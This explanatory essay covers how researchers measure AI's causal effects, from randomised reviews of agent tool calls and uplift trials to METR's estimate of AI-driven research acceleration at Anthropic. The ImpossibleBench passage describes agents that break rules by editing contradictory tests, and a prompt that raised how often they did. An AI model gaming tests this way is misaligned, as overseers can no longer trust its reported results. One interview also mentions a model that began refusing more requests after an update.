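In *Knowing When to Intervene*, Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) record what has happened so far each time an agent proposes to use a tool. They then choose at random whether the agent goes ahead or a stronger model first reviews the proposal and may replace it. The design comes from trials of health apps that send prompts at random moments.

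They define the effect of a review at a given point as

b(h; π) = E[Y(1; π) − Y(0; π) | H = h]

where h is everything recorded so far, Y(1; π) and Y(0; π) are the final outcomes with and without a review now, and π is the rule for all later reviews. The rule matters because a review now is worth less if a later one would catch the same mistake. Sawarni and colleagues estimate the effect with later reviews still random, and again with no later reviews. They also estimate the total gain from a policy, such as reviewing every proposal to cancel an order, compared with never reviewing anything.

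In τ-bench Retail, a simulated shop, reviews helped an agent based on the small model GPT-5 nano complete more tasks. The benefit was clear when the agent cancelled orders or changed items, but not when it changed payments. For an agent based on Claude Haiku 5.5, reviewing requests to look up information had almost no effect on average, but reviewing requests for account details helped.

In ToolSandbox, a simulated phone, reviewing time and calculation tasks raised GPT-5 nano's score by 1.8 points, though this estimate is uncertain. Reviewing just one tool in that group, a converter from dates to timestamps, raised the score by 6.9 points (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 12.6). But the researchers looked at 49 groups of tools without adjusting for the number of comparisons. Even if reviews made no difference, we would expect two or three of the 49 intervals to exclude zero by chance. The researchers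 recommend confirming promising results in a separate trial.

The third benchmark, ImpossibleBench, includes programming problems with contradictory tests, which an agent can pass only by breaking the rules. The random intervention was a message encouraging the agent to edit the tests. The message raised the rate of violations by 3.3 percentage points after the agent's first failure and by 9.4 points when it had one attempt left, though the second estimate is too imprecise to establish that the effects differ. There is stronger evidence that the effect depended on how close the agent was to success. The message raised violations by 5.7 points when at least 80% of the tests were passing, and by only 0.3 points when fewer than half were.

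The experiment randomized which agents received the message, but not which agents were close to success. It shows that the message is more harmful when an agent is close to success, but the closeness itself may not be the reason. Problems that an agent nearly solves may differ from the others in some way that also makes cheating easier.

Sawarni and colleagues also checked whether they could predict the effects of policies they had not yet tried. Using 2,280 randomised runs in the simulated shop, they forecast the gains from nine review policies, then applied each policy in 456 new runs. All nine policies produced an estimated gain, and eight of these gains fell within the forecast's 95% interval. This check was possible because the researchers could run the same shop thousands of times with the same agent, reviewer and kinds of customer.

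## What have randomised trials of AI assistance found?

A human programmer, unlike an agent in a simulated shop, remembers a task after doing it once, so researchers measuring how much AI helps people have to compare different tasks or different people. They often use random assignment to make the comparison fair. Such experiments are called uplift studies. Uplift is the change in what people achieve that access to an AI system causes, and it can be negative.

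*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) cites two earlier experiments that found speed-ups of 56% and 21% on coding tasks. In the first, programmers built a very basic web server, a task that probably resembles much of the text that models learn from. Other studies looked at real work but measured output by lines of code or the number of changes submitted. AI can raise those counts without making anyone more productive, for example by writing longer code that does the same job.

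### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

Becker and her or his co-authors' employer, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), is a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do.

Their trial ran from February to June 2025. They recruited 16 experienced developers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help improve. On average, the developers had worked on their projects for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether the developer could use AI on that task. The developers earned $150 an hour.

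The coin toss assigned tasks, not people, so every developer worked under both conditions and differences in skill largely cancelled out. The developers defined each task before the toss, so access to AI couldn't change what counted as a task. When they could use AI, most chose Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Screen recordings suggest that they chose not to use AI in about 16% of these tasks, so the trial measured the effect of being allowed to use it.

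The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. Tasks took 19% longer with AI allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The gap in the raw averages was 34%, but the developers' own forecasts show that the AI group had slightly harder tasks by chance, and Becker and colleagues adjusted for this.

Economists, machine-learning experts and the developers themselves had all wrongly expected AI to save time. The economists predicted a 39% reduction, the machine-learning experts 38% and the developers 24%. After finishing the study, the developers still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time, although they were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest.

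Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, they knew their projects very well, and the projects were large and complex. The AI was also unreliable (developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions), and it lacked the unwritten knowledge that people pick up over years on a project. They found evidence against six others, including cheating and unfamiliar software. These findings are tentative, because a trial of this size can't test 21 explanations separately.

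Several of the five are supporting factors in Cartwright's sense, and many other settings would lack them. Someone starting a small project or working on unfamiliar code might have saved a lot of time with the same tools. Becker and colleagues also expected that more reliable AI could speed up even experienced developers on mature projects.

### Losing the control group

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 projects. By then, many developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. METR (2026) reported these estimates alongside the earlier one:

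| Group | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new estimates suggest a time saving, but both intervals include zero. More data of the same kind would narrow the intervals but would not make the estimates reliable, because the trial was losing the people and tasks that AI helps most.

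More developers than before refused to take part, because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% told METR that they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

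An invented example shows how much withheld tasks can matter. Suppose developers withhold a fifth of their work, measured by the time it would take them without AI. AI saves 4% of the time on the work they submit and 50% on the work they withhold. The true saving is 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 50%, or about 13%, but the trial finds only 4%. The answer changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Share of work withheld | True saving if AI saves 50% on withheld work | True saving if AI saves 90% on withheld work |
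|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 13% |
| 20% | 13% | 21% |
| 40% | 22% | 38% |

The trial would find 4% in all six cases. METR knows roughly how many developers withheld tasks, but not how much of their work they withheld or how much time AI would have saved on it. It thinks the problem affects a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. There is also chance error. If we apply the 13% correction to both ends of the interval for new developers, the true saving could be between 3% and 22%.

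Some developers also failed to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If people give up on the tasks that take longest without AI, the completed tasks make unaided work look faster than it is.

Agents also made the time records less reliable. A developer might start an agent on one task and work on another while waiting. If the two tasks run side by side for an hour, the developer could record an hour for each, although only one hour passed.

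METR concluded that AI probably saved developers more time in early 2026 than in early 2025, but that its data were only very weak evidence of how much more. It expects the problem to get worse as AI becomes more useful, because fewer people will agree to work without it and those who do will be less typical.

### Six other ways to measure

METR is considering six other approaches. One is to run shorter, more intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay. People may agree to give up AI for a few days but not for several months, so fewer would drop out or withhold tasks. But a short experiment can't measure what people gain from months of practice.

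A trial could also randomise developers instead of tasks, so that each person uses AI for everything or for nothing. Nobody would then have a reason to hold back particular tasks. But more people would probably refuse to take part, because they might have to do all their work without AI. The estimates would also be less precise, since the trial would compare different people and some programmers are much faster than others.

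Researchers can also give everyone the same fixed tasks, which participants can't withhold but which may not resemble the work they would choose for themselves. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used this design to study how long it takes to reproduce a published result from a paper's code and data. Five researchers made 50 attempts on 20 papers, half of them with an AI agent. Working by hand took 2.11 times as long. The real gap is probably larger, because five of the 25 manual attempts hit a three-hour limit and none of the attempts with the agent did. But all five participants also co-wrote the paper, and Nadgir and colleagues had no independent way to check whether the reproductions were correct.

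A fourth approach tests what agents can do alone. These tests are easy to repeat with each new model, but agents that score well may not produce useful work. Becker and colleagues had early evidence that agents could often write the core of a solution to tasks like those in their trial, but left out documentation and tests that the projects required, so a developer would still have had to complete the work.

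Questionnaires are cheap and can reach people who would not join a trial. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, academics and company founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording.

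AI can increase the speed of work more than its value because it changes what people choose to do. Suppose a researcher normally spends 40 hours a week on analysis. With AI, she finishes the same analysis in 36 hours and spends the other four building a dashboard that would have taken 40 hours by hand. She has done 80 hours' worth of work in 40, so her speed has doubled. But if the dashboard is only as useful to her as two more hours of analysis, the value of her work has risen by 5%. METR recommends measuring value instead of speed, which was the measure used in earlier surveys such as Anthropic's polls of its own staff.

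Both figures are survey respondents' own estimates, not experimental results. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to do so. Respondents also estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when it was slowing down the developers in the first trial without their realising it. The two groups did different work, so both findings could be right. But METR's own employees, who knew about that trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could see the public output of two of them, and concluded that both were exaggerating.

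The remaining option is observational data, such as records of who used AI at work and what they produced. These records can cover thousands of people doing their normal jobs, but those people chose when to use AI.

### AI tools in the workplace

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company for 28 months. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double productivity within a year, measured by pull requests merged per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed code change, which reviewers normally check before it is merged into the product. The company reached its target in the tenth month.

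Many other things changed during those ten months, so the doubling alone doesn't show what AI contributed. He and colleagues used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in an exposed group with the change in an unexposed group. For example, suppose developers who start using AI produce 30% more pull requests than before, while colleagues whose AI use stays the same produce 10% more. The researchers would attribute an 18% increase to AI (1.30 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 1.18). Developers at this company started using AI at different times, so the researchers could make this comparison many times.

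Output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI, then kept rising with use. It reached about 1.5 times its earlier level under the strictest controls for the calendar month, and doubled only after roughly nine months of use. A trial that lasts a few weeks would miss most of this growth. But the company was unusually favourable to AI and did not limit its use, so He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound, not an industry average.

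The design assumes that, without AI, adopters would have followed the same trend as their colleagues. Early adopters were already far more productive than other developers, but this alone doesn't bias the estimate, because the method compares each person with their own past. The estimate would be biased if people tended to start using AI just as they joined a busy project. It could also be distorted by interference between developers. If those without AI wrote less code because they were busy reviewing their colleagues' code, the gap between the two groups would exaggerate the benefit of AI.

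Goodhart's law is a concern with a target of this kind, since engineers can double their pull requests by cutting each one in half, but He and colleagues found little sign of this. The added pull requests were larger than before, and extra working days explained at most a fifth of the increase. Code review did weaken, however. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, automated tools took over much of the checking, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The company didn't have to reverse or repair changes more often than before, though some damage from weaker review might take longer to appear.

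*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, cites less reassuring workplace data on quality from the software company Faros AI. Across 22,000 developers, individual output rose, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request rose several times faster.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI increased coding activity far more than it increased software releases. Bottlenecks are one possible reason. If a release takes ten days, five for writing code and five for review and testing, doubling the speed of writing shortens the whole process by only a quarter. A trial that accurately times individual coding tasks can therefore overstate how much faster a company will release products.

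### Novices in a biology laboratory

Researchers can keep a control group away from AI more easily when they manage the laptops that participants use. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, which studied whether AI could help novices make a virus, a skill with both medical and dangerous uses. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. They blocked AI on the internet-only group's laptops and network, and only four of that group's 76 members later reported using AI to help with the study.

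The main measure was whether participants completed three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio between these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. If AI had truly raised the rate from 6.6% to 13%, a trial of this size would probably not have shown a statistically significant difference.

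The trial showed signs of a smaller benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. This is weaker evidence than 22 independent comparisons would provide, because anyone who reaches a late step has usually passed the earlier ones. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a model they chose after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

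The trial is good evidence that access to mid-2025 AI did not make completion common among novices working alone for eight weeks. It doesn't rule out a moderate benefit, and it provides no direct evidence about 2026 models or people with more training.

The kind of task may matter as much as the model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares studies of AI and weapons-related knowledge, lists one in which access to AI made 57 novices 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks. The models included Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Opus 4, all from about the same period as those in the laboratory trial, so newer models can't explain the difference in results. However, the two studies also differed in their participants and measures. Knowing what to do in a laboratory doesn't give someone the practical skill to do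 it, and participants in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

### Standards for future trials

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out 33 guidelines for running such trials, grouped under five principles. The principles concern whether a trial measures the right thing, isolates the cause, produces results that apply elsewhere, supports its conclusions statistically and can be checked by others.

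The guidelines set a significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, instead of the usual 0.05. The first METR trial wouldn't meet this standard, because its interval of 2% to 39% only just excludes zero. The study of reproducing papers would meet it, but its five participants were also its authors, and a strict threshold reduces chance findings without making the sample more representative.

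Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. A common complaint was that AI models change during a trial. One practitioner described a model that began refusing more requests after an update, and the team could not return to the earlier version. A trial can still measure the effect of access to a changing system if each update reaches everyone at once, but if some participants get an update before others, they are no longer all receiving the same treatment. The guidelines recommend fixing the model version for the whole trial, though people may have moved on to a newer model by the time the results appear.

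Control groups can also be contaminated by participants who use AI anyway. Anyone with a phone can use a chatbot, whereas patients in a drug trial usually can't get the drug without the researchers. Suppose AI cuts a task from 100 minutes to 80, and a quarter of the control group secretly uses it. The control group's average then falls to 95 minutes, and the measured saving shrinks from 20% to about 16%. Some of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees recommended restricted laptops, or an amnesty after the trial in which participants can admit to cheating without losing their pay or facing another penalty.

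Control conditions change over time even when participants follow the rules. Search engines now include AI summaries, which Becker and colleagues allowed in tasks without AI but Nadgir and colleagues did not. People also get better at using AI, so repeating a trial six months later may give a different result. Comparing each new model only with the one before it can hide a large change. If each model makes people 10% more productive than its predecessor did, ten successive models make them about 2.6 times as productive.

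One practitioner suggested drawing control groups from staged releases of AI products, which companies often use because they can't serve everybody at once. If technical limits rather than customers' eagerness decide the order, the people still waiting can serve as controls without giving up anything they already have. The comparison measures what the new product adds to the AI tools people were already using, and it ends when the last group gets access.

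## How much of the recent acceleration in AI development was caused by AI?

A trial can measure how much time AI saves on a coding task, but faster coding doesn't necessarily lead to better models sooner. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast that month as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its research and development.

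Attributing the acceleration to AI requires an estimate of how fast Anthropic would have improved its models over the same months without the extra help from AI. Nobody can observe that speed. Other frontier developers are poor comparisons because their researchers have also been using more AI, and the companies copy one another's ideas and hire one another's staff.

### A change in the slope

METR's main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index designed by Epoch AI. It combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standard tests of ability) into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. The simplest analysis of this kind fits two straight lines that meet at the date of the change:

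S(t) = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − T)

Here S(t) is the score at time t, a is the starting level, T is October 2025, b is the earlier slope and c is the change in slope after T. Suppose scores rose by 10 points a year before T and 19 points a year afterwards. Then b is 10, c is 9, and scores are rising (10 + 9) ÷ 10, or 1.9, times as fast as before. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress on this measure also became 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

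The counterfactual is the old line extended past October 2025. METR had no unexposed company for a difference-in-differences estimate, so the extra 0.9 includes the effects of anything else that changed at Anthropic around that time.

The confidence interval makes the estimate look more certain than it is. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR tried other assumptions about how the difficulty of the benchmark tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

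The estimate also depends on which models are in the data. Anthropic published a figure of 1.7 with its model Haiku 5.5, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. These newer models also help distinguish a lasting change from a single jump. If progress normally adds 10 points a year and one breakthrough adds another 9, scores rise by 19 points that year and by only 10 the next. Each additional model that fits the faster trend makes a single jump a less likely explanation. But METR had only a year of data after the change, and according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, three of the unreleased models finished training between July and October 2026.

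An unusually slow period before October 2025 would exaggerate the acceleration, and METR lists this among the reasons its estimate could be too high. If Anthropic's normal pace was 13 points a year, a pace of 19 is only 1.5 times as fast. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

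Even a real change in slope doesn't show what caused it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well several curves predicted data not used to fit them. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability and attributed the change to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. A new training method, such as the one used for these models, can speed up progress even if people develop it with little help from AI.

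### Ruling out other causes

METR's next step resembles Mill's method of residues, in which the investigator subtracts what known causes explain and attributes the rest to the remaining cause. This works only if the list of causes is complete and the investigator knows roughly how much each one contributes.

METR confidently ruled out one rival explanation, faster growth in training compute. Anthropic's compute use kept growing, but steady growth contributes to both the old slope and the new one, so it can't explain the difference between them.

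Hiring is harder to rule out. Brinsa reports that one person METR interviewed called it probably the biggest factor in the acceleration. A company that recruits its rivals' best researchers also slows those rivals down, so one company's acceleration may not reflect the industry's. Todd raises a similar problem with revenue in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Anthropic's revenue grew at an annualised rate of 81 times in early 2026, but part of that growth came from taking market share from other companies, which can't continue indefinitely.

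METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began. It guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure.

METR also held about 15 interviews, which helped explain how AI might speed up research. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. Such accounts are good evidence of a mechanism but weak evidence of how large its effect is, because the developers in METR's first trial thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down.

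In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff reported that the best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times as productive as without AI. METR gave these answers very little weight because people had answered with little thought, by clicking on emoji, and because a gain in one person's productivity is different from a gain in the company's overall pace.

Most, but not all, of the METR team members who worked on the assessment accepted a figure of about two. METR wrote that it would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3.

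### Evidence that outsiders can't check

Anthropic gave METR access to scores for unreleased models, training records, internal surveys and staff between 12 August and 29 October 2026. In return, Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. METR reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of progress in training methods and details of possible bottlenecks. METR could say that its conclusions depended on redacted evidence, but outsiders can't examine that evidence or tell whether they would also have arrived at 80%.

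Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and accepted that the redactions make them harder to check. But he argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks. His argument is stronger for training methods than for some other evidence. For instance, a rival would learn little about how to train a model from an estimate of how much hiring contributed.

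Anthropic's earlier public statements show why outside access matters. In a public report in August 2026, it wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version also gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's view that the public version understated the acceleration overall. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but says they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

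METR takes no payment from Anthropic, but it depends on companies for access, and it acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. Bot Mutiny also reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities. METR therefore couldn't say whether safety research had sped up as much as the rest.

### A share of the acceleration or a share of progress?

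It would be easy to misread METR's 80% as the share of Anthropic's progress that comes from AI. If the earlier rate of progress is 1, the current rate is 1.9 and the increase is 0.9. AI's share of the increase is 80% of 0.9, or 0.72. That is only about 38% of the current rate, since 0.72 ÷ 1.9 ≈ 0.38. The result varies widely within the range METR considers plausible:

| Current rate (earlier rate = 1) | AI's share of current progress if it caused 50% of the acceleration | AI's share if it caused 80% |
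|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 12% | 18% |
| 1.9 | 24% | 38% |
| 3 | 33% | 53% |

These percentages leave out any help AI was already giving before October 2025, because that help is part of the earlier rate. The calculation also combines an estimate for the whole year after October 2025 (the 1.9) with a guess about the end of that year (the 80%), after AI's contribution had grown.

AI's share of the acceleration also depends on the order in which we add the causes, as it does in an ablation. Suppose that AI multiplies the rate by 1.61 and everything else that changed multiplies it by 1.18, for a combined factor of 1.9. Taking AI away from the company in October 2026 would lower the rate from 1.9 to 1.18, a loss of 0.72, or 80% of the acceleration. Giving the same AI to the company in October 2025 would raise the rate from 1 to 1.61, or 68% of the acceleration. Both calculations are correct, but the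 first estimates what would happen if Anthropic stopped using AI now.

### Why faster engineers don't speed up progress equally

Staff reported a 12-fold gain, much larger than the 1.61-fold gain in this example. Staff may have exaggerated some of the difference, but we would expect a gap even if every answer were accurate, because research needs compute as well as labour. An engineer who can set up an experiment in an hour may still wait days for the chips to run it.

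Economists describe such limits with a production function, a formula that relates inputs to output. A simple one for AI research is

P = L^α × K^(1−α)

where P is the rate of progress, L is research labour (including work done by AI), K is the compute available for experiments, and α measures how much labour matters. One published estimate is that AI had made engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. If compute is fixed and the engineering gain applies to all research labour, this implies a value of α between about 0.3 and 0.39. With α at 0.35, AI would have to make labour almost four times as productive to speed up progress by 1.61.

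This formula assumes a particular answer to a disputed question, which is how easily labour can replace compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is high, researchers who are short of chips can make up for it by thinking harder about which experiments to run. When σ is close to zero, extra labour is useless without extra compute. A more general formula allows for both:

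P = (0.35 × L^ρ + 0.65 × K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where σ = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ)

As σ approaches 1, this becomes the simpler formula. If we set labour and compute to 1 at the start and then increase only labour, progress speeds up by these factors:

| Elasticity of substitution | Labour × 1.6 | Labour × 4 | Labour × 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 1.36 | 1.47 |
| 1 | 1.18 | 1.62 | 2.39 |
| 2 | 1.19 | 1.82 | 3.47 |

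A 1.6-fold gain in labour has almost the same effect in all three rows, so we can't use evidence from the early days of AI assistance to determine which row is right. The rows differ greatly once AI makes labour 12 times as productive. In the first row, even unlimited labour would speed up progress by a factor of no more than 1.54. If that row described Anthropic, AI could have sped up progress 1.61-fold only if it also made better use of the chips, perhaps by catching mistakes before an expensive run.

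In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their basic model suggested that labour can readily replace compute, with an elasticity well above 1. The elasticity was close to zero in a second model, which assumed that useful experiments have to grow with the largest models, so that the same amount of compute is enough for fewer of them each year. With observational data on only four companies, the answer depends on which assumption about experiments is right.

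Better research methods are also only one source of progress. Suppose half of Anthropic's earlier progress came from steady growth in training compute and half from better methods. If compute kept growing at the same rate, better methods would have to arrive 2.8 times as fast for overall progress to be 1.9 times as fast (0.5 + 0.5 × 2.8). METR had thought a large acceleration would be surprising, because new ideas become harder to find and progress depends so much on compute.

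AI's effect on research may also feed back on itself, since better models help build still better ones. Suppose AI did all the research, and doubling the efficiency of its software doubled the research it could do. If each doubling of total research effort produced more than one further doubling of efficiency, the doublings would come faster and faster. If it produced less than one, progress would slow down unless people or chips made up the difference.

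Thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human help, less than a year away, but a single change in slope can't establish that. Over one year, a company whose pace rises once from 1 to 1.9 and stays there produces much the same record as a company whose pace is still rising. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it said it was not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

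### Anthropic's earlier accounts

In April 2026, before METR's assessment, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview, then its most powerful model, scored well above the company's earlier trend. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research, not to help from AI. But it also reported that its technical staff estimated a roughly fourfold productivity gain from the model, which it said was consistent with its own experience.

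These two claims are compatible because of the order of events. Any AI contribution to Mythos Preview's jump had to come from weaker models or from its own early versions. The fourfold gain would affect later models, including the unreleased ones that METR examined.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that the productivity gain was probably less than fourfold. It proposes counting a gain as fourfold only if Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI entirely in exchange for its technical staff doing everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. Its low-confidence guess was a gain of about 1.55 times. With α at 0.35, a fourfold gain in this sense would speed up progress by a factor of about 1.62, and a 1.55-fold gain by a factor of only about 1.17.

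METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of staff surveys in a May 2026 review of the company's February report on Claude Opus 4.6. The report had used a survey to argue that the model was far from automating research. METR objected to the survey's small sample and to its coarse questions and their framing, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked that AI could greatly accelerate research long before automating all of it. METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but based this on other evidence. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR had no remaining complaint about how Anthropic presented the evidence, but still recommended larger surveys with more detailed answers.

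The February survey suggested that AI played a small role, and the October polls suggested a very large one. METR gave little weight to either because it objected to how the companies' staff were questioned.

Companies can use some measures that don't rely on staff estimates. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reported that each engineer was contributing eight times as much code a day as before, but warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, although its own models made the ratings. Outside researchers have proposed other measures, such as how researchers divide their time and what share of the research budget goes to computing instead of people.

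All these figures measure the treatment, how much a company uses AI, rather than the outcome. A company could hand a quarter of its research to AI and gain little if that quarter consisted of experiments it would otherwise have skipped as unpromising. If companies recorded each team's AI use and results every month, researchers could check whether the teams that used more AI also improved more. Even then, a correlation might arise because the best teams adopt AI first.

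### What an experiment inside a company would need

To remove that worry, a company would have to choose at random which of its researchers go without AI. It should assign whole teams, because members of a team share code and ideas. Each team would try to improve the same training recipe, and the company would measure the compute-equivalent gain of each team's improvements every few months.

Every team would need its own fixed supply of compute. Otherwise, teams with AI might submit so many experiments that the others had to wait longer for chips. The comparison would then exaggerate the benefit of AI, just as displacement exaggerated the benefit of counselling in the French job-counselling trial. The comparison could also understate the benefit of AI if teams without it used software that AI had written for their colleagues.

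The trial would have to be large. Suppose luck and talent vary so much that one team in six makes more than twice the typical team's progress, and one in six makes less than half. If AI speeds up research by a factor of 1.6, a typical trial with 20 teams would give a 95% interval from about 0.8 to 3.1, which includes 1, or no effect. With 80 teams, the interval would be about 1.2 to 2.2, but few companies have 80 comparable research teams.

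The company could learn more by also doubling the compute of half the teams in each group. If labour and compute are hard to substitute (σ = 0.5) and AI makes labour four times as productive, doubling compute raises progress by 79% in teams with AI and by 48% in teams without it. If they are easy to substitute (σ = 2), the gains are 44% with AI and 61% without it. The company could therefore tell whether chips are becoming the bottleneck by comparing which teams gain more, which it can't learn from surveys or trends in benchmark scores.

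A frontier developer would be reluctant to run this experiment while its rivals kept using AI everywhere. It might accept a smaller version, in which new teams work without AI for their first few months and an outside evaluator publishes the results without naming the improvements the teams found. This would measure what AI adds to a team in a company that already relies on AI. Comparing teams can't show what AI adds to the whole company, because that depends on how the company would do if nobody in it had AI.

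## What did chip export controls do to AI development in China?

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, hoping to slow Chinese AI development and protect the American lead. To judge whether the restrictions worked, researchers have to estimate how Chinese AI would have developed without them.

The controls could affect how many advanced chips Chinese companies obtain, how much computing power they have for training, how far their models trail American ones, how good China's own chips become, and how openly Chinese developers release their models. These outcomes can move in different directions. For example, a shortage of foreign chips might hold back this year's models while helping a Chinese chipmaker find customers.

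### The controls from 2022 to 2026

The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) lists the main export-control steps up to September 2025. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) and National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) cover the later ones.

| Date | Main change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences required for the most advanced AI chips, such as Nvidia's A100 and H100, and for some chipmaking equipment |
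| October 2023 | Limits extended to the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had designed to fall just below the 2022 limits |
| December 2024 | New limits on high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, and on more chipmaking equipment |
| January 2025 | A worldwide licensing system, the AI Diffusion Rule, which the government dropped in May 2025 without enforcing it |
| April 2025 | Licence required for the H20, another chip designed for China; sales approved in August for 15% of the proceeds |
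| January 2026 | Case-by-case approval for the more powerful H200, with a cap on quantities and a 25% tariff |
| November 2026 | Licences required for data centres anywhere that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies, and for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil |

On 17 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping even the chips that the US government had approved for China. It didn't explain why.

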